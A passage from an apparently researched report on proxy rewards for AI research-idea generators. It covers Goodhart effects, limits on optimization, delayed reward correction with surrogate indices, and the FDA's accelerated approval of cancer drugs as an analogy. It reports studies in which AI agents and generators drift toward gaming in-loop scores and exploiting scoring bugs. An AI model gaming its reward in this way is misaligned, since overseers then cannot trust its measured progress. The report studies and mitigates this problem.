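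The ideas had become simpler and more alike. At the start, 51 of 128 pre-training ideas proposed one of two common changes: swapping one standard normalization layer for another, or averaging parameters over recent checkpoints. By the end, 119 did. The model also wrote much less reasoning before each idea. Ideas with long reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, and a failed run scored zero.

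Fewer failures could explain much of the higher average. The starting recipe's pre-training reward was about 0.307. If every idea that ran matched that reward, a rise in the success rate from 63% to 80% would by itself raise the average from 0.194 to 0.246.

The best-of-*n* formula shows how a higher average can leave the best idea no better. For normally distributed rewards,

expected best = average + standard deviation × *m*(*n*).

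Standard reinforcement learning rewards the average quality of ideas, although a research group usually cares about its best idea. With 128 ideas, *m*(*n*) is about 2.59. If training raises the average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread, the expected best falls from 2.59 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.59 = 1.80.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies and stopped each early. Showing the model earlier results brought no clear gain. A bonus for length kept the reasoning long but didn't raise the total reward. A penalty for resembling earlier ideas kept the ideas varied but didn't make the execution reward rise any faster. They also didn't test whether any of the ideas, from search or from training, still helped at a larger scale.

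### Variety that disappears beneath the code

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar narrowing without changing the generator's parameters. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly edited the code for one of four tasks, such as training a small language model or tuning one to follow instructions, and kept the edits that improved an in-loop score. Every ten edits, the researchers audited the results on other benchmarks of the same ability, and they left a further set untouched until the end.

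After 300 edits, an average of only 41% of the in-loop gain appeared on the untouched benchmarks. To check the method, He and colleagues applied 12 improvements from published recipes one at a time, and 93% of their gain carried over to the audit. For eight edits designed to help only the in-loop score, 11% of the gain carried over.

The agent still edited different lines in different ways, so a simple comparison of the code showed no loss of variety. But the edits served a much narrower range of purposes. By the 200th iteration of the pre-training task, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimizer's settings. In one run, the agent raised a warm-up period from 200 steps to 240 and later cut it to 220.

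A plausible explanation from He and colleagues is that language models already tend to make familiar kinds of edit, small adjustments pass the acceptance test more reliably than ambitious changes, and the history shown to the agent then fills with accepted small adjustments. Raising the randomness of the model's output barely helped.

In a control where the loop drew edits at random from a fixed list, in-loop gains were only about half as large as the adaptive agent's, but 74% to 81% of them carried over to the audit. Multiplying the in-loop gains by the share that carried over suggests that random edits delivered 81% to 98% of the adaptive agent's audited gain, depending on the task.

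The team then compared several limits. The last column multiplies the first two, so it is approximate.

| Method | In-loop gain, relative to no limit | Share found on untouched benchmarks | Gain on untouched benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 41% | 0.41 |
| Return the version with the best audit score | 0.91 | 57% | 0.52 |
| Undo edits when the audit falls too far behind | 0.95 | 62% | 0.59 |
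| Favor rare kinds of edit and reject near-repeats | 0.99 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Undo edits and protect variety | 0.98 | 74% | 0.73 |

Protecting variety worked better than either audit method alone, and it needed no audit data. Si and colleagues, however, got a weak result from their similarity penalty, possibly because it compared the words of the ideas, whereas He and colleagues compared meanings and kinds of edit. The experiments also differ in that only Si and colleagues retrained the generator. He and colleagues used small models and mostly three runs per task, and even their untouched benchmarks do not measure full-scale results.

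### What each limit guarantees

| Limit | Guarantee | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer candidates | An error that affects a share *s* of ideas picks the winner at most *n* × *s* of the time | The error is common, or training has made it common |
| Early stopping | The true reward does not fall, if the assumed bound on the proxy's error is right | The proxy is worse than assumed |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | The average change in the model's output stays small | A few rare outputs earn enormous scores |
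| Random choice from the top share *q* | No kind of idea becomes more than 1/*q* times as common | Bad ideas were common from the start |
| Ensemble of proxies | Independent errors partly cancel | The proxies share a blind spot |
| Diversity quota | No one kind of idea takes over | The proxy is wrong about every kind, or the categories are superficial |

The random choice can protect against rare scoring bugs much better than the penalty does. Suppose the company picks at random from the top 10% of ideas. Each of those ideas becomes ten times as likely as before, which gives a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. The scoring bug that affected one idea in 1,000 can now affect at most one choice in 100. A generator trained under a KL limit of 2.3 could still produce bugged ideas 43% of the time, because the limit applies to the average change and a rare kind of idea can become far more common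 without exceeding it.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version. With light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty can keep raising true value. With heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring for learned judges. Execution rewards may have heavy tails, because a single bug can change a score greatly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did no better than stopping training earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

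At ρ = 0.7, an idea chosen at random from the top 10% has an expected true value of 1.23, compared with 1.76 for the highest-scoring of 100.

Ensembles help to the extent that their members make different mistakes. If four proxies each have a correlation of 0.7 with the true value and independent errors, their average has a correlation of 0.89. If half of each proxy's error variance is common to all four, the correlation is 0.78. For example, four one-hour runs with different random seeds would all miss an instability that appears after a week.

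The guarantee for early stopping comes from Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Training at first changes a system's behavior in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. Eventually some behavior can go no further, since a system can't take an action more often than always. Training then has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues describe the disagreement between proxy and true reward as an angle θ. Their rule stops training when

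proxy gain per unit of change in behavior < sin θ × the highest possible rate.

Training stops when progress drops below 17% of the highest rate if θ is 10 degrees, and below 71% if θ is 45 degrees. In small simulated environments such as grid worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments, and the rule prevented every such fall. But it also gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall, even though most would still be rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule.

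### Setting the limit from audit results

Karwowski and colleagues note that a designer who can sometimes measure the true reward can estimate θ from those measurements. A company could also try to find the peak without the theory. It would save versions of the generator at several levels of optimization pressure, run a random sample of each version's ideas at full scale, and see where the average and the best results stop improving. It would then need fresh results for the audit.

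A designer doesn't have to find the peak exactly. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve, stopping at a fraction *x* of the distance to the peak gives 2*x* − *x*² of the peak gain, so stopping 20% short loses only 4% of it. If the peak were at 1,400 candidates, stopping 20% short would mean choosing from about 150. Overshooting by 20% loses the same 4%, but going twice the distance to the peak loses the entire gain, so a designer who is unsure where the peak is should stop early. In He and colleagues' experiment, returning to the version with the best audit score gave up 9% of the in-loop gain but still did better on the untouched benchmarks than continuing to the end.

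Limits on optimization sacrifice the most value when the extreme scores are real. Suppose the one idea in 1,000 with the enormous score is a breakthrough rather than a bug. Choosing the best of 1,000 ideas would find a breakthrough 63% of the time, while choosing randomly from the top 10% would find one about 1% of the time. A bug and a breakthrough would get the same proxy score, so no limit based on that score can separate them. The company can instead withhold the reward for such an idea and test it immediately in a larger run.

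## How can late outcomes correct earlier rewards?

When full-scale results arrive, some ideas that a company rewarded months earlier turn out to be bad, but the generator has already learned from those rewards. Delayed reward correction uses these results to revise the reward and then the generator. US drug regulators have run a similar system since 1992, approving some drugs provisionally on a surrogate endpoint and deciding later whether the approval should stand.

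### Accelerated approval of cancer drugs

FDA's *Project Confirm* explains how accelerated approval works for cancer, the field with the most such approvals. A drug can receive accelerated approval if it improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". For cancer drugs, the surrogate is usually the response rate, the share of patients whose tumors shrink or disappear. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. If it doesn't, the company can withdraw the drug for that use, or the FDA can do so after a public hearing.

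The FDA had granted 333 accelerated approvals based on surrogates across all diseases by June 2025, according to its *CDER Drug and Biologic Accelerated Approvals Based on a Surrogate Endpoint* (2025). For cancer, IntuitionLabs (2026) counted 125 confirmed uses and 56 pending ones on the FDA's lists in August 2026. BioCentury's *FDA's April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026) reported 31 withdrawals as of May. By these cancer counts, about 59% of the approvals have been confirmed, 15% have been withdrawn and 26% are pending.

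Confirmation of a drug's accelerated approval doesn't always mean that the drug has shown a clinical benefit. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that, of 46 uses granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, but only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* defines this as longer survival or better quality of life. At least nine of the 29 converted uses had therefore not shown a benefit by that definition.

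Some of the required trials could not have shown a clinical benefit anyway. FDA's *Ongoing* list includes a cell therapy for leukemia, Breyanzi, whose maker has to study 50 patients and report the response rate and how long responses last. That is a more precise measurement of the surrogate. (The FDA accepts response rates for traditional approval in some rare cancers, where randomized trials are impractical.)

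Conversion can also take a long time. The five conversions on FDA's *Verified Clinical Benefit* list for January to July 2026 took between 14 months and almost ten years, and the leukemia drug Clolar took more than 17 years. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* gives an average of three years when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 4.9 years when it started later. Both averages exclude approvals still awaiting conversion, so they probably understate the usual wait.

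In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval. Since then, the FDA has often required companies to complete trials that had already begun. The wait is still long. The lymphoma drug Beqalzi received accelerated approval in May 2026, and its confirmatory trial is due to finish in September 2030.

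### Why a provisional reward needs a deadline and a default

Every accelerated approval comes with a projected completion date for the trial meant to verify the drug's benefit, but nothing happens automatically when that date passes. The trial of the lymphoma drug Columvi had a projected completion date of September 2024, and the approval was still listed as pending in 2026. A failed trial doesn't automatically end an approval either. The FDA calls an approval "dangling" if it continues after a trial has failed to verify the benefit. It sometimes allows this when patients have few other treatments and there are reasons to think the problem was with the trial rather than the drug.

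A provisional decision can also lead to others that rely on the same surrogate before any benefit is confirmed. In 2016, the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, after a small trial found a slight increase in the protein dystrophin. *Confirming Hope*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the agency later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. At the time of the memo, no completed study had confirmed a benefit from any of them. The memo recommends reviewing every accepted surrogate each year and dropping those that fail to predict clinical outcomes.

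Doctors can respond to negative trial results before a regulator does. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes research in which use of several cancer drugs fell after negative confirmatory trials. A generator, by contrast, keeps what it learned from a mistaken reward until someone retrains it.

The company should therefore decide in advance when each reward expires and what happens then. Otherwise, the easiest course is to keep using the old reward. For example, the company could require full-scale results for at least 40 of 50 randomly chosen ideas within six months. If it misses that target, it could by default leave ideas of that class out of training until the results arrive.

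It should also start the follow-up early. Patients are reluctant to join a trial with a placebo group once they can get the drug from their doctor. Engineers may be just as reluctant to train a full-scale model without a change that is already part of the standard recipe.

### The surrogate index

While it waits, the company needs the best forecast it can make from the early signals. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early signals into one prediction of the late outcome. The method uses two data sets. The new experiment records the early signals and who received the treatment, but not the late outcome. An older data set records the early signals and the late outcome, but not the treatment.

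The older data supply the index, which is the expected late outcome *Y* for someone with early signals *s* and background characteristics *x*:

index(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *s*, *x*].

The researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment. In a randomized experiment, the estimated long-term effect is the treated group's average index minus the control group's. If the index is linear, this is the same as multiplying the treatment's effect on each early signal by that signal's weight and adding the results.

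Suppose the company uses its old records to estimate weights of 0.5 for the one-hour score and 0.8 for the speed of learning at the end of the hour. A change that raises the score by 2 points but lowers the final speed by 1 unit has a forecast gain of 0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. The score term alone would give a forecast gain of 1.

The forecast is correct on average under three assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning | How it could fail in one-hour runs |
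|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Treated and untreated cases are comparable once researchers adjust for background characteristics. | Engineers tune the settings more carefully for runs with the change. |
| Surrogacy | Once the early signals are known, the treatment says nothing more about the outcome. | The change causes instability that begins after a week. |
| Comparability | The same early signals imply the same expected outcome in the old and new data. | The old records come from much smaller models. |

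Surrogacy is again Prentice's strictest condition, but several signals together can come closer to meeting it than any one alone. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online advertisement. If clicks have predicted purchases in the past, an index built on clicks alone will overrate a clickbait ad that attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error, because those visitors soon leave.

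Adding more signals doesn't remove hidden confounding. People with a lot of free time may use a website heavily both this week and next year, even if this week's use has no effect on next year's. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding makes the forecasts too high. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where researchers can't observe the confounder.

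### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the program and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for nine years. The program raised the average employment rate over the 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points.

Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's late results and tried to predict them. They built the index from the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using information about who had received the program there.

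| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Forecast from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Someone who assumed the early effect would last would have forecast almost twice the true gain, because the program's effect faded.

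The test was easier than most research forecasts would be, since the early signals included employment itself and the first six quarters were part of the 36-quarter average. The forecast was accurate even though its assumptions held only partly. With six quarters of data, Athey and colleagues found no sign that the program affected later employment in ways the early signals missed. But the comparability assumption failed, because people in Riverside had significantly different outcomes from people elsewhere with the same early signals.

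Six quarters of data are not enough to tell a loss from a gain unless the researchers assume both surrogacy and comparability. Dropping surrogacy left a range from an 18.6-point loss to a 12.4-point gain, and dropping comparability instead left a range from a 7.6-point loss to a 19.4-point gain.

Netflix has tested the index on decisions, which is closer to how it would be used in a reward. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared forecasts made after two weeks with results after two months. Of the changes that the index identified as significant improvements, 79% were significant improvements at two months. The index identified 65% of all the changes that were significant improvements at two months.

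*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used the index to train a policy, a rule for deciding which customers to target. Policies trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. The policy trained on the index gave results similar to one trained on actual 18-month revenue. However, *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison had little statistical power. The study also covered only one round of training, whereas a generator trains on its reward repeatedly.

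GAIN gave people help for a limited time, but many training changes, such as a new optimizer, act on every step of a full-scale run, long after the first hour. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the ordinary index is biased for treatments that continue and still have direct effects later. Their version forecasts the early signals one period ahead, then uses those forecasts to predict the next period, and so on. In two experiments on WeChat, each with more than a million users, it reduced bias by an average of 59.8% compared with simpler forecasts.

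### Correcting the reward step by step

A company could use late results to correct its rewards as follows:

1. Log every idea with its early signals, its reward, the version of the generator that wrote it and its chance of being followed up.
2. Predict each idea's final outcome from the early signals, and save the prediction.
3. Run the chosen ideas at full scale and record how far each outcome falls from its prediction.
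4. Refit the reward model with the new outcomes.
5. Update the generator with the corrected rewards.

Suppose the generator has written 1,000 ideas, and the reward model gives them an average predicted chance of success of 0.30. The company follows up 50 at random, and their outcomes average 0.12 below their predictions. The corrected average for all 1,000 ideas is

0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18.

If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.4 ÷ √50, or about 0.06. The 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.29, so the original predictions were almost certainly too high, but the size of the error is still uncertain.

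Subtracting 0.12 from every reward would cancel out in training, so the correction has to differ between ideas. Suppose half of the 50 ideas were changes to the training data and half were designed to make learning start faster:

| | Training data | Faster start |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas followed up | 25 | 25 |
| Average error | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Original reward for one new idea | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Corrected reward for that idea | 0.33 | 0.23 |

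The original rewards favored the faster start, and the corrected ones favor the data change. But 25 results per class are too few to be confident in this reversal. The difference of 0.20 between the average errors has a standard error of 0.11. The company would need about 63 ideas in each class for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Until it has that many, partial pooling would move both corrections toward −0.12.

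Updating the generator is harder than refitting the reward model, because nobody can subtract the effect of one bad reward from its parameters. The company can continue training the current version with the corrected reward, but this works poorly if the generator has almost stopped proposing data changes, since training can reinforce only ideas the generator still produces. The company can instead return to a version it saved before the mistaken rewards took effect and repeat the training from there, which takes more computing time but restores the lost variety.

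Nobody appears to have tested this whole procedure on a research generator. A company that tries it would need fresh outcomes to audit the result.

### Late, outdated and missing outcomes

Some topics produce results sooner than others, so the first correction will mostly reflect the faster topics. Statisticians study a simpler version of this problem, called a bandit problem with delayed feedback. In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. With delayed feedback, they keep choosing before earlier results arrive. For example, a store keeps choosing which advertisements to show, even though a customer who sees one today may not buy until next week.

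The worst response is to count a missing result as a failure. Suppose the company follows up 100 ideas on a quick topic, where 10% succeed, and 100 on a slow topic, where 30% succeed. After six months, it has most of the quick results but few of the slow ones:

| | Quick topic | Slow topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results so far | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Successes so far | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Success rate if missing results count as failures | 9% | 9% | 9% |
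| Success rate among results so far | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Success rate after weighting | 10% | 30% | 20% |

Counting missing results as failures makes the topics look equally good, although the slow one has three times the success rate. Leaving out missing results gives the right rate for each topic but too low an overall rate. Dividing each result by the chance that it would have arrived by now corrects both errors. Each quick result then counts as 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1 ideas and each slow one as 1 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.3, which gives the correct overall rate of 20%.

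Weighting by topic fails if bad ideas can be identified sooner than good ones. A training run can collapse in its first week, for instance, but it has to finish before anyone can call it a success. Early results would then be nearly all failures. In that case, the company should wait until a whole batch of ideas reaches its deadline, or model how long successes and failures each take to appear.

When the options stay the same, a delay costs little more than the poor choices someone makes while waiting. A research generator changes during the wait, so the results describe ideas from an older version. Here the company can weight each old result by

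(how often the new version proposes such ideas) ÷ (how often the old version did).

Suppose the old version proposed data changes and faster starts equally often, but the new one proposes 20% data changes and 80% faster starts. Each old data result gets a weight of 0.4 and each faster-start result a weight of 1.6. With the errors from the earlier example, the average correction changes from −0.12 to 0.2 × (−0.02) + 0.8 × (−0.22) = −0.18. Unequal weights also reduce precision, so the 50 results are only about as informative as 37 equally weighted ones.

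These weights work only if ideas in a class still behave as they used to. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, report that they often don't. The experts generally agreed that an index works only for experiments of the same class, and that even then it can go out of date. For example, a company may find that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If it then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more users will be active that day, but not because they have formed the habit that used to keep them active. Reweighting the old results can't correct for that, so the company has to keep measuring the long-term results of ideas from each new version of the generator.

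Ideas that nobody pursues have no outcome at all, and companies usually pursue the ones that look best. If the company logged each idea's chance of follow-up, π, it can still estimate the average outcome of all *N* ideas:

average prediction + (1 ÷ *N*) × sum of (outcome − prediction) ÷ π,

where the sum covers only the ideas it followed up. In the earlier example π was 0.05 for every idea, so each of the 50 errors counted 20 times and the correction came to −0.12 as before. This estimate is called doubly robust, because it is right on average if either the predictions or the chances are right. When a lottery decides which ideas to pursue, the chances are known exactly, so even a poor reward model does not bias the estimate.

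Very small chances of follow-up make the estimate unreliable, though. Suppose the company follows up 40 of the top 100 ideas and only 10 of the other 900. Each of those 10 results counts 90 times, so changing one from a failure to a success raises the estimated average by 0.09. If some ideas had no chance of follow-up, the company has to rely on the model's predictions for them.

The formula also fails when people choose by instinct and don't record the probability of each choice. Sigerson and colleagues found this to be common in online experiments, where teams tend to stop tests early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad. The experiments that run long are therefore a poor guide to extreme ideas, which are the ones a generator learns to produce.

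Athey and colleagues offer a similar set of methods for the surrogate index. One models the outcome, another reweights the old records, and a doubly robust third combines the two. In the job-training test with six quarters of data, the three methods gave estimates of 6.1, 6.3 and 6.5 points, so the choice of method made little difference. The choice matters more when the model is poor or the weights are extreme.

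### When scientists change their minds

A reward based on experts' opinions can also go out of date because those opinions change. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate ideas in their own fields twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, the researchers rated six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. They didn't know that the published idea would be the same both times.

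The researchers' ratings of this repeated idea were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59 (1 means perfect agreement). The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, but the increase was not statistically significant. A change of less than about 4.4 points in one person's rating could be noise. How much importance the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other criteria did not change detectably.

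Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted a model judge to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas from the same pool. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the repeated idea's score rose even more. After subtracting each person's change in rating for the repeated idea, the difference was −0.16 points.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from fitting the judge were temporary. The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval for the corrected difference runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes a worthwhile improvement. Subtracting one noisy rating per person also adds noise to the comparison. The study provides clearer evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards drift in a particular direction.

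If a company fits a reward once and never revises it, the reason experts' ratings vary matters. If experts simply become more generous to every idea, the change cancels within each training group. Random inconsistency remains, and a reward model fitted to one rating per idea will learn some of it as if it were a real preference. Collecting several ratings per idea reduces that problem. If experts come to value different things, the company has to refit the model, and the Duke study is too short to show how often.

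Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated ideas in every round of ratings. The company could keep a fixed set of perhaps 20 ideas, mix them with new ones, and have experts rate them all each time it refits the reward. If the ratings of the fixed ideas rise along with those of the new ones, the generator probably hasn't improved. If the ranking of the fixed ideas changes by more than the usual noise, the old reward no longer matches what the experts prefer.

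## When is a faster signal worth the risk of misdirected search?

A company could test fewer ideas and measure the final outcome for each, instead of validating, auditing and correcting a proxy. Which approach finds better ideas depends on how well the proxy predicts the outcome and how many proxy tests the company can run for the price of one final test.

### Many quick tests or a few final ones

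Suppose a budget pays for either 100 one-hour runs or 5 full-scale runs, and the company wants the best single idea it can find. Assume that a full-scale run measures an idea's true value without error. The best-of-*n* formula then gives the expected true value of the winner, in standard deviations above the average idea:

| Tests | Correlation with true value | Expected value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
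| 100 one-hour runs | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.51 = 1.25 |
| 5 full-scale runs | 1 | 1 × 1.16 = 1.16 |
| 100 one-hour runs | 0.4 | 0.4 × 2.51 = 1.00 |

The two approaches break even at a correlation of 1.16 ÷ 2.51 = 0.46. A company may not know whether its correlation is above or below that. If it estimates a correlation of 0.5 from 49 pairs of one-hour and full-scale results, the 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.68.

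A cheaper proxy lowers the break-even point, but slowly:

| One-hour runs for the price of 5 full-scale runs | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 |

These figures assume that values and errors are normally distributed, that good ideas are no harder to find when the company needs 100, and that the correlation holds even for the highest scores. Noise in the full-scale runs would favor the one-hour runs. If full-scale results correlated with true value at only 0.8, the break-even correlation for 100 one-hour runs would fall to 0.37. Very large errors in the one-hour runs would favor the full-scale runs.

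### Throughput and validity in drug discovery

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) used a similar model to study why the drug industry's inflation-adjusted research cost per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though its tools became far more powerful. During the 1980s and 1990s, for example, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold.

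In the model, every candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a true value in patients. A company advances the candidates whose scores pass a threshold, and Scannell and Bosley calculated what share of those would succeed. They call the correlation between score and true value the test's predictive validity. Over much of the range they examined, changing this correlation by 0.1 made more difference than testing ten times as many candidates. When validity was very low, extra testing hardly helped. The break-even figures show a similar tradeoff. Going from 100 to 1,000 one-hour runs lowers the required correlation from 0.46 to 0.36.

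Several mediocre tests in a row worked less well than one good test. With a single test at a correlation of 0.9, the company screened 14 candidates for every true success. With three tests at 0.6, it screened 70, and a smaller share of the candidates it chose were true successes.

Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research became less efficient partly because, once the best tests had led to good treatments for some diseases, researchers moved on to diseases with worse tests. This explanation is a hypothesis, and their model shows only that a small loss of validity could have cancelled a large gain in throughput. The main results also assume normal distributions, although other distributions often gave similar answers.

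A one-hour run could lose validity in the same way. After a generator has found most of the improvements that show up within an hour, the remaining ones may appear only at full scale. The company might not notice the loss, because it can count its tests exactly but can only estimate their validity.

### Random error and shared bias

A correlation of 0.5 does not show whether the proxy's error is random or biased. Random error changes each time the company repeats a test, while bias stays the same and often affects a whole class of ideas.

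Suppose true values have a variance of 1, bias adds 1 and random error adds 2. The correlation between measured and true values is then 1 ÷ √4 = 0.5. If the company averages four runs per idea, the variance from random error falls to 0.5 and the correlation rises to 1 ÷ √2.5 = 0.63. But no number of repeats can raise it above 1 ÷ √2 = 0.71, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias. Scannell and Bosley make the same distinction between random error and bias for disease models, some of which give consistent results that have little to do with patients.

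Testing more ideas can also offset random error. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) considers how to divide a fixed pool of users among online experiments. When untested ideas were plentiful, the best plan was to run several orders of magnitude more tests than companies usually do, even though each test would be much noisier. This result assumes that extra tests require no resources other than users.

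Bias is more dangerous for a generator, because each round of training starts from the results of the last. Suppose half of a generator's ideas are changes to the training data and half are designed to make learning start faster. The proxy slightly overrates the faster starts, so each round multiplies their odds by 1.1. After *k* rounds, their share is

1.1<sup>*k*</sup> ÷ (1 + 1.1<sup>*k*</sup>).

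The last column shows what would typically happen if the error were just as large but favored a randomly chosen class in each round:

| Rounds | Share of faster starts with a constant bias | Typical range with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48–52% |
| 10 | 72% | 43–57% |
| 20 | 87% | 40–60% |
| 50 | 99% | 34–66% |

A bias toward faster starts hardly matters in one round, but over 20 rounds it raises their share of the generator's ideas from half to 87%. If faster starts improve full-scale models by an average of 0.2%, compared with 1% for data changes, the average gain from the generator's ideas falls from 0.6% to 0.3% over those rounds. Correcting the bias at that point stops the share from growing, but the share stays at 87% until new rewards bring it down.

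The growth rate in this example is plausible. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, a mistaken prediction raised the share of proposals with one optimizer change from 30% to 79% in 64 steps, so the odds grew by an average of about 3.5% per step.

The same problem develops more slowly in medicine. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* warns that a cancer drug approved on a misleading surrogate can become the standard treatment, and researchers then compare later drugs with it. Likewise, if a useless training change enters the company's standard recipe, every later comparison run will include it. A weak surrogate can also be reused for other drugs because, according to FAS, developers treat the markers on the FDA's public list as accepted, whatever the evidence behind them.

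### Time saved and effects inflated in cancer trials

*Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2019) measured how much time surrogates save by examining the trials behind 188 approved uses of 107 cancer drugs. Some approvals depended on response rate, and others on progression-free survival, which is how long patients live without their cancer getting worse.

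| Basis for approval | Median length of trial | Time saved after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival or patients' own reports | 33 months | – |
| Progression-free survival | 31 months | 11 months |
| Response rate | 25 months | 19 months |

The adjustment accounts for how quickly trials recruited patients and how many earlier treatments those patients had received. The baseline for comparing the surrogates is a typical survival trial of about 46 months. Response-rate trials save less time than one might expect, partly because the FDA often wants to know how long the responses last.

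By the adjusted figures, a company could run about 8.5 response-rate trials in the time it takes to run five survival trials one after another. Under the earlier assumptions, the surrogate would need a correlation of about 0.80 to break even. The required correlation is lower if the limit is patients rather than time. The median response-rate trial enrolled 136 patients and the median survival trial 676, so five survival trials' worth of patients would be enough for about 25 response-rate trials, and the break-even correlation would be about 0.59.

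Many cancer surrogates have a trial-level correlation with survival below 0.85. *The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (Prasad, Kim and colleagues, 2015) collected 65 published correlations, of which 52% were 0.7 or lower and only 23% were 0.85 or higher. The evidence was also incomplete. Only five of the 36 articles reporting these correlations had tried to find unpublished trials through registries, and those five covered only 352 of 684 eligible trials.

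Trials with surrogate outcomes also tend to report larger benefits. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (Ciani, Buyse and colleagues, 2013), the source of the earlier estimate of more than 40%, compared 84 trials that used surrogates with 101 similar trials that used outcomes important to patients. Results favored the treatment in 62% of the surrogate trials and 37% of the others. Because these were different trials of different treatments, the surrogates may not have caused the whole gap. After a further adjustment for whether a trial took place at a single hospital or research center, the estimate fell to 28% and was no longer statistically significant. The paper describes complete failures of surrogates as relatively rare.

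A one-hour run saves far more time than any of these surrogates, because a three-month run lasts about 2,200 times as long. That lets the company accept a much weaker correlation than a cancer researcher could. But a generator can also complete many rounds of biased training before the first full-scale result arrives.

### The dispute over wider use of surrogates

The Institute for Progress, in *Proxy Praxis* (2025), argues for wider use of well-validated surrogates. Shorter trials cost less and attract more investment, so companies can test more hypotheses and learn sooner from failures. The institute cites a 2015 study that found 112% more private research money going to blood cancers, where 92% of approvals relied on surrogates, than to solid tumors, where 53% did. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%.

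Dawoud, Naci and colleagues (2021), in *Raising the bar for using surrogate endpoints in drug regulation*, would allow surrogates only for chronic diseases, mainly when a trial measuring the final outcome would take too long to be feasible. One of their examples is venetoclax, which delayed the progression of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but shortened patients' lives. They also dispute the claim that stricter standards would hold back new drugs, because the FDA's demand for heart-safety trials of diabetes drugs did not appear to harm research.

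Despite their different conclusions, both sides want evidence from many trials that a surrogate predicts the outcome, and both criticize the FDA's approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. It cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, but earlier trials had shown that clearing them did not reliably slow mental decline. The Institute for Progress calls the episode "a years-long detour for the field". It also complains that regulators rarely audit the surrogates they already accept. In a 2024 review of 37 surrogates for chronic diseases other than cancer, 22 had no published meta-analysis linking them to patient outcomes, and only three had consistently strong support.

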